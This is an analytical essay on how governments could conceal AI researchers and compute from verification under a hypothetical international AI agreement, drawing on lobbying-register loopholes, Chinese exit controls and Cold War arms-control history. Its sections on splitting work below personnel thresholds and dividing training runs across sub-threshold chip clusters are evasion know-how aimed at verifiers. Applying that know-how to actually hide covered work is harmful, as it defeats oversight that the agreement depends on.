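Governments can find some of these people by comparing records. Song and Guan advise Chinese clients who hold a "backup passport" from a country they have no real connection with to give it up, since officials can now compare passport use, travel histories and household registration across databases. They add that a mismatch between someone's identity papers, bank accounts and tax residence may trigger a review under the reporting standard. But tax authorities run these checks to collect tax, and a government that had arranged Anna's paper residence itself would not want to search the same databases.

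An outside verifier who got access would also find many innocent people. IMI Daily's *China Orders Its Emigration Agents to Register, Reversing 2018 Deregulation* calls China one of the world's largest sources of customers for investment migration, the trade in residence and citizenship. Most of those customers are presumably not AI researchers. China's new border rules require the agents who sell these services to register with the immigration authorities and, according to Song and Guan, forbid them to help officials and military personnel obtain foreign nationality or residence unlawfully. A military researcher who nonetheless has a second passport may therefore have got it with the government's help, which would be a reason to look more closely.

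Borrowed identities cause a different problem, because the employer may not know whom it has hired. North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs at foreign companies by applying under other people's names. An honest employer then reports a name, nationality and address that belong to someone else. If Anna used a real Uruguayan programmer's identity, the contractor could give Uruguay a complete staff list and Uruguay could pass on all of it, but Anna's name would still be missing. A verifier would need to meet the supposed programmer in person and ask about the work.

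### Why a secret project might avoid people like Anna

Even so, Anna would be a strange choice for the core of a secret project. She lives in Montevideo, where Canada cannot easily stop her from talking and a verifier could meet her without a Canadian visa. Scher and colleagues suggest that states offer whistleblowers asylum and money. Her employer's funding crosses a border, like the money behind the Taiwanese fronts, so a foreign bank can see it. She can work from home only if the hidden cluster is connected to the outside world, which a careful government would want to avoid.

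A state would more likely use foreign contractors for work that looks ordinary in isolation, such as preparing data or writing software to run finished models. It would keep the people who understand the whole project at home. Missing a foreign contractor may therefore matter less to the verifier than missing a domestic engineer, unless the contractor had helped train the main model.

Innocent cases could easily outnumber guilty ones. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers. A company that cannot bring a researcher to California may employ them where they are, perhaps through a local contractor, and from outside that arrangement looks just like Anna's.

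### China's exit controls

When a state keeps its specialists at home, all five facts are in one country, and China has increasingly done this. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official announcement of the border rules that took effect on 15 September, focused on travellers' safety and did not mention technology.

Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in the translation published by Sinocism, allows the commerce ministry and other central authorities to stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken rules on export control, technology transfer or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit for this ban, although its other exit bans last between six months and three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to give written reasons,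 but if national security could suffer, "the person need not be notified".

Readers disagree about how far the travel restrictions go. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) called them "sweeping". CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, sees a clear legal basis for banning travel on national security grounds even when nobody has broken a specific export rule. It cites reports that China stopped Manus's chief executive from leaving in March, in connection with the Meta deal and months before the regulation existed. Song and Guan read Article 4 more narrowly. They say it requires a violation, creates no general system of exit approval, and does not let the authorities keep someone in China merely because of their job or employer. The wording does require a violation, but the phrase "or other regulations" gives the authorities broad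 discretion.

The permission requirement for AI specialists appears to be a separate measure, and it does depend on a person's job. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that agencies were applying it to people whose advanced AI work they considered strategically important. Some engineers at private companies previously had to report travel plans but did not necessarily need approval, according to the Bloomberg text carried by ThePrint.

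Bloomberg reported in September that the requirement now covered some families too. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg also said that the measures are not a blanket travel ban and that it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted specialist's family. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the legal basis is uncertain. The approvals may resemble the internal permission that some Chinese employers already require, which Song and Guan distinguish from a formal ban enforced by border officers.

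### A list that already exists

Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*, which also relays Bloomberg, reports that the authorities add people to the travel list for their strategic value rather than their seniority or employer. This detail matters most to a verifier because, if it is right, officials have already made much of the judgement that a personnel declaration would require.

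A verifier who obtained the travel list, either from a defector or from China under a requirement in the agreement, could compare it with the declaration. Some mismatches would be false alarms, since the travel list includes company founders and chip executives who may do no covered work. A junior engineer on a hidden team might be on neither list.

Extending the controls to families also means that more people know the controls exist. If each member of a hidden team of 150 had a spouse and a child who needed permission to travel, up to 300 more people could learn that the state considered someone in their household important. They would not necessarily know about the project, but it would be hard to cancel their visits to relatives abroad without giving some reason.

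Travel controls also help a state conceal its researchers in other ways. A researcher who can't leave the country can't easily claim asylum or talk freely to former colleagues at a conference abroad. The controls also make visa records less useful as a check. While travel was easy, an engineer who had gone to three foreign conferences a year and suddenly stopped would stand out. If hundreds stop at once because they need permission, the one who has joined a secret project no longer stands out.

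According to ThePrint, engineers with global ambitions may respond by going abroad earlier in their careers. They would then be Chinese citizens living in one foreign country and perhaps working remotely for a company in another. Keeping today's specialists in China could therefore put more people in Anna's position in a few years.

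## Could the work be divided so that nobody has to be declared?

A state can keep its specialists at home, in their ordinary jobs and under their own names, and still truthfully leave them off the list if none of them does enough covered work to reach the threshold. The agreement needs a threshold because otherwise the state would have to name every electrician who visits the data centre and every professor who answers a question by email. But the threshold applies to each person separately, and the government decides how to divide the work among them.

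### What the threshold could measure

Under a time threshold, a state would have to declare anyone who spends more than a certain share of their working hours on a covered project. The state can keep everyone below the threshold by spreading the work over more people. It can also under-report hours, which is a breach but hard to prove, because staff usually record their own hours and a verifier has little to compare them with.

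If the agreement instead required the state to declare everyone in certain roles, such as the head of a pretraining team, hours would no longer matter. The state could respond by abolishing the role and having five "advisers" with other jobs make the team's decisions together. Interviews should detect this fairly well, since most employees know whose approval they need.

An access threshold would cover anyone who can start a job on more than a set number of chips, or who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Computers log access automatically, so these logs are better evidence than timesheets, although the state runs the computers that keep them. The state could avoid this rule by having two operators submit every job. Forty researchers could then write code and read the results without having an account on the cluster. The state would have to declare only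 the operators, who would look like ordinary technicians.

### Sixty jobs and 400 people

Suppose a covered project needs 60 full-time people, and the agreement requires the state to declare anyone who spends at least 20 per cent of their time on it. If 400 people each spend 15 per cent of their time on the project, they supply the same number of hours (400 × 0.15 = 60), and the state doesn't have to declare any of them.

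In practice, 400 part-timers would not be enough. Fifteen per cent of a 40-hour week is six hours. If each person needs three hours a week for meetings and for catching up on what the others have done, only three remain for the work itself. A full-time engineer with the same three hours of overhead still has 37, so matching 60 of them would take 740 part-timers.

The state could waste less time by grouping each person's hours together within the period over which the agreement measures them. If that period is three months, someone could work on the project full-time for two weeks and then leave it for eleven, spending 15.4 per cent of their time on it. The state would need 390 people to keep all 60 posts filled this way. Each person could concentrate on the project while there, but every post would change hands every two weeks.

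Dividing the project on paper would take even fewer people. If the threshold applies to each project separately, an engineer can spend 15 per cent of the week on each of six nominally different projects. The engineer then does covered work for 90 per cent of the week while staying below the threshold on every project, so 67 people are enough.

The table compares these arrangements. The last column uses the higher of the two leak rates from Grimes's model and assumes that everyone involved understands what the project is.

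| Arrangement | People | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 60 | 7% |
| Six hours a week, no overhead | 400 | 37% |
| Six hours a week, three lost to overhead | 740 | 56% |
| Two full weeks each quarter | 390 | 37% |
| Six projects on paper | 67 | 8% |

The state could reduce the risk by not telling most of the 400 what their work is for. That might work for a task like cleaning data, which managers can hand out in batches. It would work much less well for a failing training run, because the people trying to fix it need to know what the others have changed.

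The project would also lose most of its best people's time. If it depends on ten leading researchers, each could work only six hours a week, and hiring more junior staff wouldn't make up for that. A state might instead hide those ten in full-time posts and divide the other 50 jobs among 334 people. Only the ten full-time posts would break the agreement, and a verifier who found some of the 334 would have no breach to report.

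### Washington's missing lobbyists

The United States has applied a 20 per cent rule to its register of individual lobbyists since the Lobbying Disclosure Act became law in 1995. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives the current definition of a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months.

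The percentage is measured against time spent on the client, not the whole working week. A consultant who gives a client 100 hours of general advice in a quarter could therefore add 24 hours of lobbying without registering, because 24 is less than a fifth of 124. An AI agreement with similar wording would let an organisation reduce the covered share of an engineer's time by adding lawful work.

The number of people on the register fell by about a fifth, from close to 15,000 in 2007 to just over 12,000 in 2012, according to Mother Jones' *Washington’s Vanishing Lobbyists Hide Behind the Rules* (2013), which used figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, a group that tracks political money. Over the same period, annual spending on lobbying rose from nearly $3 billion to about $3.3 billion, though inflation explains most of that increase.

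The 20 per cent rule alone can't explain why the decline began around 2008, because the rule was by then more than a decade old. Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) describes the timing as puzzling. Lobbyists and their lawyers most often blamed a 2007 ethics law and President Obama's executive order on ethics. The Center's director, Sheila Krumholz, said in Roll Call's *As Numbers Shrink Lobbyists Seek More Rules* (2011) that she had no easy explanation but suspected the 2007 law, which introduced criminal penalties and so gave people who lobbied only a little a reason to stay off the register.

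According to that account, many people ignored the loophole until being listed had serious drawbacks. For AI researchers, being listed would have serious drawbacks from the first day, because a rival government would read their names.

The Center also found that 46 per cent of lobbyists who were registered in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same organisation (UPI, 2013). The study concluded that much of the decline was "not a decline at all", according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013). But having the same employer doesn't prove that someone is doing the same work. The law firm Patton Boggs said that its other registered lobbyists had taken over most of these clients, according to Roll Call's *The Curious Cases of Vanishing Lobbyists* (2013). And some people had registered out of caution when they didn't need to, according to HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies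 Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010), so their departure made the register more accurate.

### Counting people who did not register

Timothy LaPira, a political scientist, tried to estimate how many lobbyists were missing. The slides *Shadow Lobbyists* describe a random sample of 367 people from a commercial directory with 31,967 entries. LaPira classed 285 of them as lobbyists. Of these, 136 were registered and active in 2012, 52 were registered but inactive, and 97 were not registered. Scaling these counts up to the whole directory gives about 13,000 unregistered or inactive lobbyists and 11,850 active ones.

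The method's estimate of active lobbyists is within 5 per cent of the official count of 12,389, which is a useful check. But the method is based on only 285 people, so the hidden share could be anywhere from roughly 46 to 58 per cent. The definition is a bigger problem, because the number of missing lobbyists depends mostly on what counts as lobbying. The definition used here includes people who do policy work without contacting officials, many of whom would have no duty to register even if they did it full-time. James Thurber, who has studied lobbying for more than 30 years, puts the number of people in Washington lobbying and advocacy at around 100,000, according to Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016).

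In *Shadow Lobbyists*, D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023) looked for evidence of hidden work in lobbying firms' revenues. They identified 43 former members and staff of Congress who had joined large lobbying firms without registering. When one arrived, the firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent, about as much as a registered lobbyist of median skill would add. Unregistered recruits who had never worked in Congress had no comparable effect, so extra staff alone did not explain the increase.

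If the 43 were obeying the rule, they were matching the median lobbyist in less than a fifth of the time. D'Este and colleagues conclude that either these people were exceptionally good or many of them were over the threshold. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, is a famous case. He joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a "policy advisor", and the firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but he did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

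The extra revenue doesn't necessarily mean many hidden hours of lobbying. In a revised version of the paper, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) found that it came mainly from new clients. A former senator may attract a client through reputation and then leave the lobbying to colleagues. The sample is also small.

A verifier could still adapt the method. If a site declares five researchers but runs a number of experiments that would normally take 60 people, the inspectors can ask who designed the experiments.

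American auditors have less reason to ask such questions. Lobbyists report their own hours, and the law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered. In its latest audit, GAO sampled 101 quarterly reports and estimated that, for about 80 per cent of such reports, lobbyists could document all the individuals named. That is fairly reassuring about the people on the register, but the audit did not cover anyone else. In 2014 the Office of Congressional Ethics made what was reportedly the first referral to prosecutors for failing to register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* (2015).

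Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reported that Congress has shown little interest in changing the law, even though it still largely exempts former lawmakers who quietly advise clients.

Evasion would probably be harder for an AI project than it is for lobbyists. One phone call from a former senator can be worth more than a month of someone else's work, so a lobbyist loses little by staying under 20 per cent. An engineer who trains large models would lose much more. But lobbyists mostly decide for themselves whether to register, while a government could plan the hours of all 400 people at once.

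### Dividing the chips

A developer can also stay under a hardware limit by splitting a training run among several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to "structuring", which means breaking up a payment so that each part is too small for the bank to report.

The 2025 draft agreement requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people wouldn't break it by accident but low enough to make secret training difficult. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work on the same task or if their connection is faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is beyond almost any home connection.

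That last condition already made it a violation to divide a banned training run among small sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an owner whose 16 chips were discovered could deny that they were part of anything larger. Unless the drafters add a similar condition to a personal time threshold, dividing the work among staff so that each stays below the threshold could be lawful as well as hard to detect.

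In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculated how far a developer could get with sites, or nodes, that each stay within the 16-chip limit. The calculation assumes the developer has up to two years and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Each node, or group of nodes, trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the system then averages the changes across the copies. Efficiency here means the share of computing work that remains useful after losses from slow connections and from copies drifting apart.

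| Training run | Nodes | Hardware cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (the draft's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% |
| 10^25 operations (a threshold in EU law) | 34 | $31 million | 37% |
| Same compute as GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 26% |
| Same compute as Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 15% |
| 10^26 operations (a threshold in Californian law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% |

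Efficiency is higher in the last row probably because the copies synchronise every three steps instead of every 18 or 19, which gives them less time to drift apart. The resulting models would also be worse than the same compute could otherwise produce, because limited memory keeps them too small. For the largest run, Rahman estimates that a single well-designed cluster could produce an equally good model with about a fifth of the compute.

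These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Covenant-72B, a real model trained in this way, gives them some support. Computing took up 94.5 per cent of its training time, so slow connections caused little delay. But it was less than half the size of most models in the simulated runs.

MIRI responded by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Under the original rule, an unregistered node could contain 50 older A100 chips, which together calculate no faster than 16 H100s but hold 4,000 gigabytes. The memory limit allows only 16 A100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of nodes needed by five.

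MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of nodes, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician who visits them would report the network. But the largest run in the table needs fewer than 5,000 nodes, and the new limit would not raise that number, because each of its nodes contains 16 H100s, which together hold exactly 1,280 gigabytes. The argument is even weaker for smaller runs. A run of 10^25 operations needs 34 nodes, and even if the new limit multiplied that number by five, a few dozen trusted technicians could maintain all 170.

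If the memory limit is not enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive and that competent adversaries might disguise the transfers.

### Why people are harder to divide

Chips can share a training run because software can average what each copy of the model has learned, but nobody can average what 400 engineers have learned. If half of them think a run is failing because of bad data and the other half blame the optimiser, someone has to investigate. Engineers must also explain to each other what they tried and why it failed, which takes time for both the speaker and the listener.

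The table shows that even chips lose a good deal of efficiency when a developer spreads them out. Human teams would probably lose more, though the simulator can't show how much. A state can make up for lost computing by buying more chips, but it can't recruit additional experienced researchers as easily.

Dividing the chips among more sites would also require more people to install and repair the machines. A technician who spends one day a month at a site is well below a 20 per cent threshold, so the state could legally omit many of the people best placed to expose the network.

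### When agents do most of the hours

According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July claiming that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. As agents take on more of this work, hours become a poorer measure of what a person contributes. An engineer could spend six hours a week setting tasks and reading results while agents worked day and night, and could accurately report working 15 per cent of full-time hours.

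Automation also makes it easier to divide the remaining human work. If agents could replace 40 per cent of the team, as the median answer in OpenAI's survey suggested, the 60-person project would need 36 full-time people, or 240 people working 15 per cent of their time. If it needed only ten full-time people, 67 part-timers would be enough. Agents might also make handovers easier by keeping a record of every experiment and briefing whoever comes in next.

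But if those ten had to be senior researchers, few governments could find 67 people senior enough. A government that couldn't might prefer to break the rule and conceal the ten.

Role thresholds would also become less useful, because a project that uses AI agents for pretraining may have no pretraining engineers to declare. An access threshold should stay useful for longer, since someone has to authorise the agents to use the chips. But one authorised person could start thousands of agents, so a state could comply fully by declaring only that person.

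## Could people be hired before the covered project formally begins?

The threshold for declaring someone depends on their part in a covered project, so the state has nobody to declare until the project exists. A government that expects an agreement could use that time to hire specialists, train graduates and find ordinary jobs for both. This would break no rule, because either the agreement wouldn't be in force yet or the covered work wouldn't have begun.

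Arms control treaties have left governments plenty of time for such preparation. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks and other heavy weapons, took effect in July 1992, 20 months after its members signed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Each member then had 30 days to submit its first declarations, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). The first declarations were therefore due more than four years after the convention opened for signature, which was enough time for a student to complete a doctorate.

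### From the first talks to the first training run

Suppose a government wants 150 people ready to train a large model. While the negotiations are still going on, it sets up a machine translation institute and hires them all there.

| Period | What the government could do | Would it break the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Recruit specialists from AI companies and pay for new doctoral places | No, because there is no agreement yet |
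| Signature to entry into force | Transfer people who would otherwise appear on the first list | Usually not, unless the text has a look-back date |
| Entry into force to first declaration | Choose job descriptions that make covered work look ordinary | Yes, if it then leaves out a covered person |
| First declaration to formal start | Keep the team together on translation models | No, if the work really is permitted |
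| After the formal start | Leave the team off the next declaration | Yes |

The period before the project formally begins is the most useful to the government because it can last for years. Translation models are smaller than frontier models, but staff who train them still learn to run a cluster, repair failing training jobs and work together. When the government orders them to start the covered project, they need little new training. If the government then fails to declare them, it may have been in breach for only a few months by the time they finish the model.

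The government also has some say over which date counts as the start of the project. It could give the date when a minister approves the budget, when engineers begin preparing data, or when the main training run begins. If the agreement applies only from the main training run, the team can do much of its work before the government has to declare anyone.

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves less room for this, because an engineer who develops a better training method is doing restricted research whether or not a project officially exists. But it requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 operations, so the team could lawfully practise published methods on small models.

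Introducing the agreement in stages would lengthen some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues consider doing this for chips, with the largest data centres declared in the first 10 days and smaller ones in the following 30, but warn that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips. This warning applies at least as strongly to a personnel list that starts with a few companies and expands later, because staff can change jobs faster than a company can move a data centre.

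Most of the hiring in these periods would be innocent. A company that expects a ban on its main line of research has good reason to move its staff to medical or industrial models, and Article VIII says such work is "permitted and encouraged". From outside, an honest company and the translation institute would look alike, since in both cases experienced people leave frontier work for a permitted field.

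The difference is whether the government intends to bring them back without declaring them. A verifier can't observe that intention directly, but it can see whether the people stay together. If 150 specialists scatter across 40 employers, a government would need months to reassemble them. If they keep the same managers and have a large computing cluster in the next building, they could switch projects in a week.

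### The Soviet tanks that left before the deadline

The CFE treaty shows how much a state can gain by acting early. It applied to the 16 members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact, and limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. States had to destroy or convert any excess, but the treaty set no limits east of the Urals.

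Governments signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) acknowledged that the country had moved 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals since January 1989. Military units there received 20,800 of them, and the rest were stored or used for replacement and repair.

American officials had expected the treaty to make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment. The actual figure was about 23,000, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991). The committee thought the Soviet defence establishment was partly trying to save equipment from destruction. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also promised unilateral cuts, and the Soviet Union had agreed with several governments in Central and Eastern Europe to withdraw its forces. Western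 governments had wanted those withdrawals for decades, so they could hardly object when trains carried the equipment east.

The movement was not a secret either. *Soviet Force Reductions*, a chapter of the committee's report, says that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told reporters in October 1990 that about 76,000 pieces of ground equipment would remain in the treaty area at the end of the year. The Soviet count at signature, including equipment that Moscow only later agreed to count, was about 68,000.

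American intelligence agencies had trouble establishing when each piece of equipment had left the treaty area. Much of it came from disbanded units or covered storage, so the agencies could see it arrive in the east more easily than they could see it leave. About 3,000 pieces arrived after the treaty was signed and may still have been in the area at signing, but nobody could prove it. Some observers put the undeclared total as high as 18,000, and the committee concluded that no one would ever be able to confirm that number. Richard Kerr, the acting head of the CIA, thought the Soviet figures described what Moscow intended to have in the area by the time the treaty took effect, if not earlier.

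A look-back date for researchers would cause the same difficulty. If the verifier finds an engineer working at a new institute in March, it may not know whether they left their old company before or after a cut-off in January. The company's payroll records would show this, but the verifier would need access to them and a reason to trust them.

### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet Union reassigned other equipment to a different service without moving it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Moscow had transferred three army divisions and their weapons to naval infantry, coastal defence units and the strategic rocket forces. Soviet negotiators then argued that the treaty did not cover land weapons held by such organisations. A blanket exemption for military posts would let a state keep researchers off the list in much the same way, by transferring them to those posts.

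The other governments noticed this at once, because all signatories exchanged detailed data when they signed. The first Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items held by these and similar organisations. After corrections in February 1991, the number was 5,457, of which 3,738 belonged to coastal defence and naval infantry. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet argument, because every weapon counted under the treaty unless it was on the list of exceptions, and that list did not mention naval units.

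Because the parties exchanged data at signature, the problem came to light while governments could still withhold ratification. The United States refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied. An AI agreement that required the first personnel list only after entry into force would give up this leverage.

The two sides settled on 14 June 1991. In the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised extra cuts equal to all the equipment it had placed in coastal defence and naval infantry. Its pledge about the equipment beyond the Urals was only politically binding.

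| | Moved beyond the Urals before signature | Pledged for destruction or conversion there | Extra cuts for coastal defence and naval infantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 6,000 | 933 |
| Armoured vehicles | 15,900 | 1,500 | 1,725 |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 7,000 | 1,080 |
| Total | 57,300 | 14,500 | 3,738 |

The binding settlement was a compromise in which neither side formally gave up its reading of the treaty. The 1,701 armoured vehicles in the rocket forces stayed outside the limits on the grounds that they were for internal security. The Soviet Union could also meet part of its obligation by converting 753 vehicles to a type the treaty did not limit. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, the conversion essentially meant replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks.

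According to the same commentary, one clause is in many ways the most important in the settlement. Under it, equipment based on land in the treaty area counts "irrespective of assignment", unless the documents name an exception. An equivalent rule for a personnel list would count people by the work they do, whoever employs them.

Moving equipment early worked better than reassigning it. The Soviet Union had to compensate in full for the equipment it had reassigned to coastal defence and naval infantry, but promised to destroy or convert only a quarter as many weapons as it had moved beyond the Urals. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a history of the treaty's aftermath, reports that Russia announced in late 1995 that it would miss that year's deadline for doing this because of the cost. The other members accepted a new date of 2000.

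Moving AI researchers early might work even better than moving tanks did. By 1995, according to a Russian general, weather and neglect had made the equipment beyond the Urals effectively useless. Researchers doing permitted work keep practising, although their knowledge of the newest methods may go out of date. But unlike tanks, they can resign or tell a journalist where they have been.

The political pledge also contained a promise that would suit an AI agreement. The Soviet government said it would not store the withdrawn weapons in complete sets for military formations, and would keep tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in separate places, which would make them harder to bring back quickly. The Senate committee likewise saw little military danger in scattered weapons and much more in units that had trained together. The corresponding worry about the translation institute is that pretraining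 specialists, cluster engineers and managers all remain in one organisation.

### How far back can inspectors look?

A look-back date removes much of the benefit of acting early. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the longest look-back periods. *Article III*, published by the OPCW, which administers the convention, requires members to declare any facility designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 primarily to develop chemical weapons, including laboratories and test sites. *Declarations*, a more detailed part of the text, applies the same date to chemical weapons that a state has transferred or received.

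The date was already 47 years in the past when the convention opened for signature, so a government gained nothing by closing a weapons laboratory the month before it signed. But a laboratory that had worked on chemical weapons only as a sideline could be left out because of the word "primarily", much as a part-time engineer can fall below a threshold. The rule also covers facilities and weapons, so it isn't a precedent for naming the people who worked there.

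A look-back date creates a duty to report the past, but inspectors still need evidence of it. South Africa gave them an unusually good opportunity to collect that evidence. The country had secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It dismantled them around the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and had never been obliged to report the weapons programme. Officials finished destroying most of the classified documents on 23 March 1993, and the next day the president announced that the programme had existed.

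*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) describes how inspectors pieced together the history of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme from the remaining papers and interviews with its principal staff. They could check much of that history against the uranium. They used thousands of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced, and found the amount consistent with South Africa's declaration. They also traced the material that the plant's operator had supplied to the weapons builders and concluded that all of it had come back.

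Other parts of the history were harder to check. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because both regarded it as ordinary metal. There were also no records of how staff had taken apart the first device.

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) gives an inspector's view of the same work. Robert Kelley was the one weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff who investigated the South African bombs. That investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds of person-days. As far as the inspectors could tell, South Africa's statements about its weapons were true, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

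South Africa cooperated because it wanted the world to believe that the programme was over. Even so, the two sides agreed in advance that inspectors would not ask about the foreign equipment, information and expertise that had helped the programme. The answers could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley considers the restriction reasonable and says inspectors could still reach a conclusion about the weapons. An inspector checking a personnel list could not accept the same terms, because the list might omit foreign experts.

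A government that hired people early to hide them would cooperate much less than South Africa did. Inspectors would also lack a check as good as the uranium, since no one can calculate how many researchers a country must have trained. They would rely more on old documents, which are easy to lose. Kelley's first lesson from these inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. In the late 1990s, the IAEA itself lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, they were shredded.

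### The record that already exists

For AI, much of the evidence is already public. Research papers name their authors and usually their employers. Conference programmes show who spoke about what, model credits list contributors, and many engineers publish their own job histories. Readers and libraries around the world hold copies of the papers, so no government can withdraw them. A government could tell people to delete their online profiles, so a verifier has reason to save copies before negotiations begin.

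With this record, early hiring does little to hide an established researcher. If someone published work on training large models in 2024 and joined the translation institute in 2026, the verifier can still find the paper and ask the state where its author works now. The record won't show the researcher's current job, but it makes it hard for the state to claim that the person never existed or has always been a database engineer.

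The coverage is uneven even today. Engineers who keep a cluster running may have published nothing, and common names cause confusion.

The bigger weakness is that the record will become outdated. Article VIII would prohibit states from helping anyone publish or teach research that the agreement bans. A government that appeared to comply could secretly train graduates in a closed institute, and their names would never appear on a relevant paper.

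Suppose that all 150 members of a hidden team have a public record when the agreement begins, and that each year the government replaces 30 team members at random with people who have none. About 77 members would still have a record after three years, 49 after five, and 16 after ten. The decline might be slower in practice, because the government would try to keep its best teachers to train the newcomers. The verifier is likely to know about those teachers already, and finding one of them could lead it to the rest of the team.

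### What "previously worked" would cover

Article IX of the 2025 draft already allows some look-back. Its interviews and employment monitoring could extend to researchers who "have previously worked in Restricted Research topics", including those who left frontier research before states signed the agreement, when the research was still legal. The article also covers people "presently working in adjacent areas", such as a team doing similar but permitted work while it waits for the covered project to begin. Together, the two groups could include most of the staff at the translation institute.

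Article IX gives no look-back date, so a state could argue in a dispute that it was never meant to cover a researcher who changed fields ten years ago. The definition of Restricted Research can also change, so the article could later cover someone because of work that was unrestricted when they did it.

New graduates are the hardest group for this wording to cover. They have no previous work, and if the state gives them jobs that seem unrelated to AI until the project starts, they aren't working in an adjacent area either. The state could lawfully leave them off the list until their first day on the project. It would have to declare them after that, but no foreign colleague would have met them.

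## Which of these omissions would later cross-checks catch?

A graduate with no publications is hard to find because the verifier has nothing to compare with the declaration. Most other people appear in some second record, such as a payroll, a journal or an airline's passenger list, which the verifier can search for names missing from the declaration. This comparison is useful only if the second record is independent of the declaration. If the ministry that compiles the declaration can also edit the national insurance database, it can delete the same 150 people from both, and the comparison will show no discrepancy.

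A cross-check can also miss people when nobody has tampered with the record it uses. Researchers who join a secret project usually stop publishing, so a list of this year's authors omits the same people as a false declaration. A list from before the project began doesn't have this gap, so old records are often better for a cross-check than new ones.

A gap can be a clue if the verifier knows what should be there. A Soviet physicist reasoned this way in 1942, and American officials believe Chinese intelligence did the same about 70 years later.

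### The fission papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Two years later, while serving in the Soviet air force, he was still following the scientific journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on nuclear fission for two years, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). Such articles had appeared regularly before the war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, so he concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. He wrote to several scientists and officials, including Stalin.

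He was right about Britain and the United States. Germany had a uranium project too, but decided not to go ahead with a bomb.

The silence was weaker evidence than it looked, because it began before the American bomb project did. Physics Today (1976) describes how American physicists censored themselves. In April 1940 the government's uranium committee left secrecy to the scientists. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, without government involvement. A reader who noticed the gap in late 1940 could have inferred that physicists were worried about a bomb, but not that anyone was building one.

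The gap lasted until after the war. The journal *Physical Review* received two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941 but didn't print them until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

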